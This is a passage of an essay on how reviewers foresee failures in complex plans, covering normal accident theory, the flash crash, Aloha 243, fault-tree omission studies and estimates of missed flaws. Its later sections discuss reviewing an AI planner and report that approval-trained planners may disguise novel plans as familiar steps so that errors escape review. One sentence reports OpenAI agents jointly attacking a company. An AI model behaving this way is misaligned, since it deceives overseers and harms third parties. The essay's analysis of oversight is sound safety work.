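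The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the American military's handling of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The military had as much reason as any organisation to be highly reliable. In one of his cases, from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the order to take off. Pilots were moving nuclear-armed fighters towards the runway when an officer drove out to stop them.

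Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. Leveson and colleagues say that his near misses could equally show how lucky the military was or how well its defences worked, since no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Both readings are fair, and the disagreement is about how to count a near miss. Either way, the alarm at Volk Field shows reviewers that careful people can overlook a link between two safety measures for years.

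### Vague categories and failures without a fault

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, attacks the theory more directly in *The limits of normal accident theory*. He objects that it covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are badly defined, and that it gives policymakers little help. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he argues that the theory does not explain even its own model case, which he attributes to management failures, especially failures to pass on information.

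Perrow had already rejected this explanation. He argued that the Babcock & Wilcox managers who sat on the memo were busy with other safety work that looked more urgent, and that the priority they gave it was wrong only in retrospect. His point about hindsight is fair, but the Davis-Besse event and Michelson's analysis independently revealed the same sequence within a few months of each other, and anyone who had seen both reports would have noticed that they concerned the same reactor design. Some of Perrow's sympathisers also see limits in his argument. Le Coze, in *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, still finds the book's message compelling, but accepts that its technological determinism is too narrow to account for the social side of accidents.

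Leveson and colleagues argue instead that both Perrow and the Berkeley researchers confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce its chemicals while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that never runs is unreliable but harms nobody. Perrow defines an accident as a failure that damages a system, but no part of the Mars Polar Lander failed. As the engineers expected, its landing legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded, but nobody had considered how the software would respond.

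A defender could answer that Perrow's article counts design errors among the failures, so the lander would qualify. But Leveson's distinction still matters in practice, because a backup for every pump in the night schedule would not prevent brown water.

### Does the theory predict anything?

Leveson and colleagues point out that industries with more complexity and tighter coupling often don't have more accidents, contrary to Perrow's theory. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet both have very good safety records. He rated manufacturing as simpler, although the category includes oil refineries and chemical plants, many of which have high accident rates. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some industries' complexity partly by their accident rates, which would make the theory circular.

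Perrow's forecasts are hard to judge. In 1981 he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power and expected about sixteen more within five years. No American power reactor has melted its core since Three Mile Island, but he did not define a near accident precisely enough for anyone to check the number. In the 1999 edition of his book he wrote that the year 2000 computer problem "could be the quintessential Normal Accident" (quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018). Very little went wrong. Governments and companies had spent huge sums on repairs beforehand, so people may be able to prevent such accidents once they know about the hazard, but it is also possible that the danger was never great.

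*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* notes that a record without a normal accident, however long, does not rule out one in the future. Normal accident theory therefore cannot be proved wrong if it is taken as the claim that an accident will happen eventually.

A narrower version of the argument can be tested. Researchers could score individual designs for interactions and slack before looking at their safety records, then compare designs that handle similar hazards. Frederick Wolf tried something like this in 2001 with American refineries and found that the more complex ones released hazardous substances more often. This provides some support for Perrow's idea that complexity raises risk, which Leveson and colleagues accept, but it doesn't show that accidents are unavoidable.

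### The flash crash

Financial markets are a useful test of Perrow's theory because his encyclopedia entry includes banking and finance among the systems the theory covers. On 6 May 2010 the main American share indexes, already down about 4 per cent that day, fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for 100,000 dollars.

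The two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint explanation that September. An investment company had used a computer program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to a share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fall ended after the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds.

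This fits much of Perrow's description. Each program followed its instructions, the damage came from how they affected one another, and it spread faster than people could react. The nearest precedent, an earlier sale of 75,000 contracts by the same company, was also a poor guide. The company had sold those contracts over more than five hours, using manual trading and several programs that took account of price, time and volume. The program on 6 May took account only of volume, and in a volatile market it finished in 20 minutes.

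The explanation also counts against the stronger parts of Perrow's theory. The loop involved about three conditions: a selling rule, a group of fast traders and a market with few willing buyers. A reviewer could have asked in advance what would happen if the program's own sales raised the volume. A five-second pause gave enough slack to break the loop. However, Perrow's warning about safety devices had some merit. Regulators introduced automatic halts for individual shares after the crash. On 24 August 2015 the market had more than 1,200 halts, which made it harder for traders to price funds that held the halted shares.

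The exchange disputed the regulators' account, arguing that the 75,000 contracts were too small a share of trading to have caused the fall. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to related offences. Experts still disagree about the cause even with a complete record of every trade, so it would have been hard to predict the size of the crash even if a reviewer had spotted the loop.

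### Interacting AI agents

AI agents may raise the same problem in other fields. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues argue that agents that are safe on their own can cause harm together by failing to coordinate, competing destructively or colluding. According to the evaluation organisation METR, several hundred OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation took part together in an attack on another company in July 2026.

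Ordinary failures are easier to study. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) uses records of teams of language-model agents doing tasks such as writing software to sort their failures into 14 kinds. About a third of the failures came from the way agents dealt with one another, such as when one agent withheld information that another needed or ignored what it had been told. Because these kinds turned up repeatedly, a reviewer could use the list as a failure catalogue for the next team of agents. But most of the recorded failures did no harm beyond a botched task, so the list is weak evidence about rare and serious accidents.

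The results from software testing probably apply poorly here. Kuhn and colleagues assume that each input has a fairly small set of values, or can be divided into a few groups whose members behave alike. An agent's message to another agent can be any text, and nobody knows how to group such messages reliably.

### What the reviewer of the night schedule could foresee

Perrow's evidence supports the claim that reviewers of a complex system will miss some interactions. He sometimes goes further and writes that "the normal accident is unforeseeable", which would leave a reviewer with little to do. But Michelson foresaw the central mechanism of Three Mile Island, Perrow's own model case, on paper more than a year before the accident. Perrow himself did not always hold this view. *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999) recommends splitting systems into units joined by monitored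 links, which makes sense only if people can do something about interactions.

Suppose the reviewers of the night schedule list 20 things that it changes or relies on, such as the reversed mains, the tanks, the price of power and the hydrants. These make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If each combination takes ten minutes to check, two reviewers could check them all in about three weeks. They might well find a dangerous triple. While the tanks fill, pressure drops in some streets. If firefighters open a hydrant there, it drops further, and if a building nearby has a cross-connection, suction could draw dirty water into the main. Cross-connections and back-siphonage are both in the failure catalogue, so the reviewers would only need to combine them with the new schedule.

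The reviewers would not find an interaction with something missing from the list. Perhaps a factory draws a great deal of water at three in the morning twice a year, and nobody at the utility has noticed because it made no difference under the old schedule. Checking more combinations would not help, because none of them includes the factory. The reviewers would do better to spend some of the three weeks asking people outside the utility what happens at night.

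The network is loosely coupled for faults that people notice at once. The tanks hold hours of supply, and the operators could go back to the old schedule the same night, so a missed interaction that turned the water brown would probably be a nuisance. The network is much more tightly coupled for faults that take a day to detect, such as bacterial contamination, because laboratory tests for bacteria usually take about a day and people would be drinking the water in the meantime. A utility could loosen the coupling by reversing the flow in one main at a time and keeping that part of the network separate until the test results came back.

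## When the knowledge behind the review is wrong

Even a reviewer with time to check every combination in the night schedule would rely on beliefs about how water, rust and pipes behave. If one of those beliefs is false, a thorough check can give the wrong answer. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, uses the term "epistemic accident" for an accident caused by a false technical assumption that engineers had good reasons to hold beforehand.

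A single false belief can cause an epistemic accident, even in something as simple as a sheet of metal, whereas a normal accident, in Perrow's sense, happens when small faults in many parts combine.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot length of its cabin tore away, leaving first-class passengers strapped to their seats in the open air. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, fell to her death, and 65 people were injured. The pilots managed to land.

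Boeing's engineers had expected that if the fuselage tore, the skin would flap open around one panel and let the air out, while the rest of the aircraft held together. They had divided the skin into panels ten inches square and put strips called tear straps around each one to redirect a spreading crack. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. The engineers also knew that tiny cracks, which they called multiple site damage, form around rivet holes as a fuselage ages, but they believed that no such crack could grow from undetectable to 40 inches between two inspections.

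They had good evidence. Airlines had flown aluminium aircraft for decades, and laboratories had studied how the metal weakens under repeated stress. Boeing drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, to imitate debris from a broken engine, and the skin flapped open as designed. It also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights the aircraft was designed for, and found no major cracks.

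The Flight 243 aircraft differed from the test fuselage in ways that nobody had thought important. Boeing had joined the skin of its early 737s with a glue that came on refrigerated tape. Tape applied too cold gathered moisture, and tape left to warm up began to set too soon. Either mistake weakened the bond. On this aircraft, salt water crept between badly bonded sheets and corroded them for 19 years, which strained the rivets. Small cracks formed at a line of neighbouring rivet holes and suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches. The test fuselage had been new, well glued and dry. Boeing later tested an old airframe, but it was also well glued and had not spent its service life in Hawaii.

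Every test involves a choice like this, because a tester can reproduce only some of the conditions that might matter. The tester chooses them with the help of the same theory that the test is supposed to check. A reviewer of the night schedule would face this problem with the flushing experiment on reversed flow, which used plastic pipe and fresh deposits, so its results may not apply to the city's old mains.

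The accident changed how engineers think about ageing aircraft. Maintenance rules had relied on a safe lifetime for the metal, but afterwards they put more weight on how cracks grow and how much damage a structure can tolerate. Downer says no similar accident has happened since. He thinks that if the aircraft had vanished into the ocean, others of the same design and age would have failed the same way, because nobody would have known what to fix.

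### Do epistemic accidents cluster in new technology?

Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in new technology, where designers depend on theories that long use has not yet corrected. He also expects engineers to learn more from them than from normal accidents. The same false belief is built into every similar design, so the accident will recur until somebody finds the belief, and finding it makes all those designs safer. A normal accident happens when familiar failures, such as a stuck valve, coincide in a way that may never happen again.

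The accident he analyses in most detail is poor evidence for the first claim, because it involved aluminium, a material that aircraft engineers knew very well. Downer admits that innovation is hard to measure, and Perrow counted exotic new materials among the reasons flying is so safe. The early failures of rockets and process plants show that new designs go wrong more often, but they don't show how many of those failures came from false beliefs.

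A better example of novelty is a possible near miss described in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019). In the 1990s, a German company altered a soil bacterium to turn crop waste into alcohol. Researchers in Oregon added it to living soil, and the wheat growing there died within two weeks. Their leader, Elaine Ingham, said the US Environmental Protection Agency had missed the danger because its initial tests used sterile soil. Other scientists disputed her account, and she withdrew a claim that the agency had approved field trials. Nobody knows whether the bacterium would have spread.

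The second claim overstates the contrast. Downer writes that the sequence at Three Mile Island might not recur in ten thousand years of running the same plant. But much of it had already occurred 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, and people could have learned from it.

Whether Aloha 243 was unforeseeable is also debatable. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the airline's maintenance, but the airline said it had met every federal requirement. The industry already knew that some early 737s had defects that made their skin crack. An inspector who considered those defects along with salt air and old age might have asked for a test on a corroded, badly glued fuselage. A rival theory is that a sudden surge of pressure, called a "fluid hammer", caused the rupture.

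Downer replies that his argument doesn't depend on Aloha. Some accidents come from false beliefs, and even the best-supported beliefs may be false, so some epistemic accidents must exist. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't show how common such accidents are, which a reviewer needs to know.

Downer's most useful point for reviewers is that a review can miss an error when the designer and the reviewer share the same false belief. The flood defences at the Fukushima nuclear plant performed as designed in 2011, but the designers had underestimated the largest possible tsunami. Regulators assessed the defences with models that contained the designers' assumption about earthquakes, so their review could not have exposed the error. He concedes that seismologists may have known better by 2011, which would make the operators' failure to rebuild an ordinary mistake.

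### The chance that the argument is flawed

A reviewer with no precedent may try to replace it with calculation from first principles, using established science to work out how likely a disaster is. Such a calculation can produce very small numbers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that these numbers are conditional, because they give the probability of disaster only if the argument behind them is sound. The full probability is

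P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the calculated risk, and P(X|not A) is the risk if the argument has a serious flaw.

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The reviewer thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 per cent chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is about 10,000 times the calculated risk. If the analysts refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total risk would hardly change.

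| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk, when the calculated risk is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million |

The correction matters only when the calculated risk is tiny. If the calculated risk were 10 per cent, the same one in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the report would barely change it.

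An error rate of one in 1,000 is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, treats such rates as a minimum, since researchers resist retracting their work. Simple slips are also common. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

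Ord and colleagues split an argument into theory, model and calculation to estimate more carefully the chance that it is flawed. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the planet's heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft to a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A reviewer can find an error like NASA's by redoing the calculation, but not one like Kelvin's, because the same theory would give the same answer.

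### How much the formula can tell a reviewer

The weak point is that nobody knows how to measure P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw in the argument doesn't make the activity dangerous. Before physicists started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, a team calculated that the chance of it creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. Five years after the collider started, two other researchers found one. The argument used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, the researchers put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original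 limit.

A sensible value for P(X|not A) is therefore the risk the reviewer would have assigned without seeing the argument. For the night schedule this might be several per cent, because stored water and reversed mains are known to cause trouble. For dropping a pencil it is practically zero. Ord and colleagues use the pencil to answer the complaint that their formula would forbid everything. They argue that, without a plausible way for a dropped pencil to end the world, not dropping it is just as likely to do so.

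The formula helps a reviewer decide when to stop refining a calculation and look for a second argument, though its inputs are too rough to give an exact risk. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A safety paper on the Large Hadron Collider at CERN used this approach. Its first argument was that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes, and we would have seen the damage. Even if they could lose their charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

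### Igniting the atmosphere, and Castle Bravo

American nuclear weapons designers twice had to predict something that nobody had seen, and the results were very different.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might set off a runaway fusion reaction in the air or the sea. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) dates the written analysis to about six months before the first atomic test, Trinity, in July 1945. But the surviving report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, so the physicists at Trinity must have relied on earlier work.

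The report, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares the rate at which fusing nitrogen nuclei would release energy into the hot air with the rate at which electrons would radiate it away. A reaction could spread only if the release exceeded the loss. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists chose to err toward "exaggerating the dangers" and assumed that every contact between nuclei produced a reaction. Even with that assumption, radiation carried energy away faster than fusion supplied it at every temperature they considered.

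They found it "disquieting" that the margin shrank as the temperature rose. But they argued that only a bomb far bigger than any under consideration, with a volume above 1,000 cubic metres, could heat enough air to the dangerous temperature. Even then, the electrons would lose further energy by colliding with light. The report concludes that it would be unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations.

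On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was the largest nuclear test the country ever carried out, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The bomb's designers had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15 megatons (Nuclear Weapon Archive).

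The bomb was the first American one with solid fuel, a compound of lithium. The designers wanted lithium-6, but it was scarce, so they used fuel that was mostly lithium-7. Their model left out what lithium-7 would do. In the explosion, fast neutrons turned the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. Radioactive debris fell over 7,000 square miles, according to the Nuclear Museum, and contaminated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

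The designers' wide range covered only the uncertainties they had put in their model. Ord and colleagues classify the error as a failure of the model rather than of the theory, since the designers understood the relevant physics. The atmosphere report was better protected against error because it used the worst value for any unknown number and did not rest its conclusion on a single line of argument. If the Bravo team had calculated the most energy that all the lithium could release, instead of the most likely yield, they might have noticed the gap in their model. Pessimistic assumptions do little harm when the answer is still "safe", but applying them to every part of an ordinary plan would rule out most plans.

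Two famous cases don't show how often such calculations are right. The atmosphere's survival is also weaker evidence for the first calculation than it seems, because nobody would have been left to record a failure.

### When the planner knows the science better than the reviewer

A superhuman planner might hold fewer false beliefs than human engineers do. If it understood how cracks join up between rivets, it would design a fuselage that Boeing's engineers of the 1960s could not have designed, and they would have had trouble accepting its reasons. Its plans might then cause fewer epistemic accidents than human plans, although reviewers would be less able to tell.

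A reviewer who checks such plans against textbook science will sometimes reject a sound one because the textbook is wrong. *Normal Accidents of Expertise* (Turner, 2010) discusses an experiment in the Homestake mine in South Dakota that counted neutrinos, a kind of particle, coming from the sun and found far fewer than theory predicted. Many physicists suspected the experiment was at fault, and the dispute lasted for decades. The experimenter turned out to be right and the theory had to change. But a planner's new theory might also be wrong, and its argument might look as convincing as one for a correct theory.

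The opposite mistake may be more likely. Sociologists of technology have found that outsiders tend to trust technical facts more than the specialists who produce them do, because outsiders don't see the doubts involved. Engineers who work on metal fatigue admit that their most elaborate calculations for real aircraft are informed guesses. A reviewer who follows only part of the planner's reasoning is an outsider and might mistake a guess for a result. The atmosphere report made this less likely by stating which quantity nobody had measured and where its margin was thinnest. Reviewers could require a planner to do the same, though its list would omit any uncertainty it had missed.

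Reviewers should also be careful about the planner's own estimate of risk. In the formula, P(not A) has to be the reviewer's estimate of how often the planner's arguments are flawed. If people had checked 300 of its arguments and found no serious flaw, the flaw rate could still be as high as 1 per cent by the rule of three. With a 1 per cent risk of disaster when the argument is flawed, a cautious estimate of the total risk is one in 10,000, whatever the planner has calculated. To bring that down to one in a billion, people would have to check about 30 million similar arguments without finding a flaw. A planner that compares many plans and proposes the one with the lowest calculated risk makes this worse, because it will tend to pick plans whose risk it has underestimated.

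A second opinion from another copy of the same planner would add little, since both copies would probably share the same false beliefs, as Fukushima's designers and regulators did. Reviewers would do better to ask for predictions they can check. Before a trial of the night schedule, for example, the planner and the utility's engineers could each write down how cloudy they expect the water to be at 20 hydrants. If the planner's figures were right where the engineers' were wrong, the reviewers would have some reason to trust its account of the sediment even if they could not follow it. But the trial would test that account only under the conditions of those nights, as Boeing's 150,000 cycles tested only a dry, well-glued fuselage.

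## What reviewers leave off their lists of possible failures

Boeing's engineers knew about the cracks in their aircraft but misjudged how the cracks would grow. Reviewers also miss failures they never put on their list.

A failure list is complete if it covers every way the plan could cause an unacceptable loss. Reviewers may find wrong or duplicate entries by reading the list, but they can't tell from it whether any are missing. That is how the reviewers of the night schedule could miss the factory that draws water at three in the morning.

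Reviewers could make the list complete by adding a line for "all other problems". That line would cover any failure they had missed, but it wouldn't help them find it. It is still useful if reviewers can judge how likely a loss from an unlisted cause is, and psychologists have tested how well people do this.

### A car that fails to start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed college students a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two more groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The researchers told all the students in the instructions that the named branches probably did not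 cover every possibility. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the task and the results in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears*.

Removing a branch from the diagram doesn't make that kind of failure less common, so students who saw a shortened tree should have given "all other problems" its usual share plus the shares of the missing branches. The researchers later repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

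| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Correct share for "all other problems" | Share they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The correct shares come from people who saw the full tree, including 93 students who gave "all other problems" 7.8 per cent. By that measure, the first group in the table moved only about a sixth of the missing probability to "all other problems". The group gave most of the rest to the branches they could still see. Batteries, for example, went from 26 to 43 per cent.

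Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. In their figures, the mechanics did a little better than that, moving about 40 per cent of the missing probability to "all other problems". But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree, so chance may explain some of their advantage over the students, and even the mechanics failed to account for more than half of the missing probability.

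In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. This result is more worrying for design review. If an AI planner's fault tree for the night schedule left out sediment, reviewers might worry too much about pumps and also think the whole schedule is safer than it is.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the car result. The first was availability, the tendency to judge something likely if examples come easily to mind. People who don't see an ignition branch may not think of ignition. The second was ambiguity. Some causes fit more than one branch, so a person might reasonably count an electrical fault under "battery" when the ignition branch is missing. The third was credibility, meaning people might trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

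Russo and Kolzow tested availability, ambiguity and credibility as separate explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the fault tree was, watched people think up causes, and separately watched them sort causes into branches. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever the tree's designers could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the effect, although people had clear ideas of what a credible fault tree looked like.

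If availability is the main trouble, reviewers should write their own list before they look at the planner's. Telling them that the planner's list may be incomplete is unlikely to be enough, because the students had been told that. A premortem, in which reviewers imagine that the plan has already failed, can also bring more causes to mind. But these remedies only bring out causes that people already know, such as the ignition system, which any mechanic could have named if asked.

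### What experts tend to overlook

Causes that have never produced a loss are the hardest to think of. Slovic and colleagues cite 1962 research by Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains tended to treat the largest recent flood as the largest they needed to worry about. Kates blamed an inability to imagine floods that had never occurred.

Slovic and colleagues also collected examples of things that experts leave out of risk assessments.

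- People misread or misuse the equipment, as the operators did at Three Mile Island.
- A failure in one part of a system disables another. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls.
- One event defeats several safety systems that were meant to be independent. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together.
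- Harm builds up slowly, like the damage from acid rain.
- People change their behaviour because of a safety measure. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but more people then built on the flood plain, and the average yearly loss rose.

The examples in this list come from famous cases, so it isn't a measurement. It is most useful as a set of questions that don't depend on the plan's history. For the night schedule, a reviewer using the item about behaviour might ask whether the utility would cut its daytime staff once the pumps ran mostly at night.

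Experts are also too sure of their answers. In 1976, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges did. Slovic and colleagues add that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a failure probability for new dams.

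### Two teams, two lists

In 2009 two teams of hospital staff in England each did an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams came from different teaching hospitals run by the same organisation, and they divided the process into much the same five steps. Each team listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 were on both lists, so together they found 83.

*Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* also used two teams, who looked at how a hospital pharmacy in Sri Lanka dispenses medicines. They listed 48 and 42 failures, but these were spread differently across the steps. For the step in which the pharmacist hands over the medicine and explains how to take it, one team listed 14 failures and the other listed 6. For the step of choosing ready-made packets, they listed 5 and 12. Given the counts at each step, at most 33 failures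 could have been on both lists.

Two different lists may each contain things that hardly matter, so Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the English teams' lists with what had gone wrong in those hospitals. They found 22 relevant reports from a three-year period, and 13 described a type of failure that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven involved doses that nobody gave and two involved a prescription for the wrong route, such as a tablet instead of an injection.

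Omitted doses were the most common failure in the reports, but neither team had listed them. An FMEA goes through the steps that people perform, which may make it easy to overlook a step that nobody performs. The failure was hardly obscure, though, and most of the reports were probably already in the hospitals' database when the teams met. The teams relied on their own experience and knowledge, and Shebl and colleagues recommend that such teams also use other sources.

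Twenty-two reports is a small number, and hospital staff don't report everything that goes wrong, so the database was an incomplete list too. But it exposed a gap that neither team could have found by rereading its own list. Reviewers of a plan without precedent have no such database to check their lists against.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

The overlap between two lists can give a rough idea of how many failures both have missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later check what share of a second catch is marked.

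Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws in a plan and another, working separately, finds 10, with 4 flaws on both lists. The first reviewer found 4 of the second reviewer's 10, or 40 per cent. If the first reviewer also found 40 per cent of all the flaws, the 12 that they found are 40 per cent of the total, so the plan has about 30 flaws. In general,

total flaws ≈ (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) ÷ flaws found by both

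The reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, which leaves about 12 unfound. This estimate changes a lot with the overlap.

| Flaws on both lists | Estimated total | Different flaws found | Estimated flaws unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 4 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 21 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

If the lists don't overlap, the formula gives no answer. Somebody also has to decide when two entries describe the same flaw, and a couple of these decisions can double the estimate. For the English hospital teams, the formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147 possible failures. The teams had found 83, so they would have missed about 64, including omitted doses.

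The formula assumes that the reviewers search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If one reviewer checks only pumps and the other only pipes, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high. Usually the estimate is too low, because both reviewers find the easy flaws. Suppose a plan has 10 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, and each reviewer finds 8 of the easy ones and 2 of the hard ones. Their lists would share about 6.6 flaws on average. The formula then gives about 15 flaws in total, half the true number.

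A second estimator, Good-Turing, uses observed failures instead of reviewers' lists. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. That chance is about the share of failures so far whose type has occurred exactly once. If a utility records 40 faults during trials of the night schedule, and 12 are the only fault of their type, the chance that the next fault will be of a new type is about 12/40, or 30 per cent.

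If any one of the 40 faults had happened last, it would have been new to the utility only if none of the other 39 were of the same type. That is true of 12 of the 40. The next fault is in nearly the same position, so its chance of being new is about 12 in 40.

Good-Turing relies on counts of past failures, so it can't help with a plan that nobody has tried. It also assumes that the next fault will arise under the same conditions as the earlier ones. It doesn't measure how much harm a new type of fault would do. A fault that poisons a neighbourhood adds almost nothing to the 30 per cent if it is very rare.

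Neither method can account for flaws that nobody involved can recognise. Suppose the plan with lists of 12 and 10 also had 50 flaws that depended on a chemical reaction unknown to science. Neither reviewer would find any of them, so the lists would still have 4 entries in common and the estimate would still be 30. The Good-Turing estimate would also stay the same if the schedule slowly raised the level of a contaminant that nobody tests for, because the utility would have no fault to record.

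A high estimate of the number of missed failures is more informative than a low one. If two reviewers' lists barely overlap, they have good reason to keep looking. If the lists match closely, the reviewers may have found nearly everything, or they may have the same training and blind spots.

### When reviewers dislike what is new

Besides listing flaws, reviewers decide whether a plan is good enough, and some evidence suggests that they mark down new ideas. In an experiment published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned expert evaluators to research proposals at a leading university, which produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, possibly because they noticed more of the faults.

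Boudreau and colleagues interpret the lower scores for novelty as bias, but those scores could be sensible if new ideas fail more often, as new rockets and process plants did. We can't tell from the scores which it was. In a design review, a low score may reflect discomfort without identifying any way the plan could fail, which would leave the engineers nothing to fix or test.

Training a planner on such scores would reward it for making its plans look familiar. It might, for instance, split an unusual schedule into steps that each resemble common practice. Reviewers would then recognise every step and might overlook the new combination.

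### How training on approval could hide errors

AI developers train many models partly on human ratings of their answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that such training tends to leave errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

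Bowkis and colleagues consider AI agents that do research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. These agents would help people assess whether the next, more capable system was safe to use. They assume that the agents are not deliberately sabotaging the work, and argue that the assessment could still be convincing and badly wrong. They support this with reasoning and examples rather than an experiment, and some steps in the argument are stronger than others.

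Human judgement is systematically flawed on some tasks that have no clear criteria for success, such as deciding how much a laboratory result tells us about the real world. Bowkis and colleagues call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". Their historical example is the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. This is a slightly awkward choice, because the belief was reasonable, since every other wave they knew about needed something to travel through. The missing hospital doses and the shortened fault trees are better evidence of flawed judgement. Some parts of a review are easy to check, though, such as whether a pump stays within its rating.

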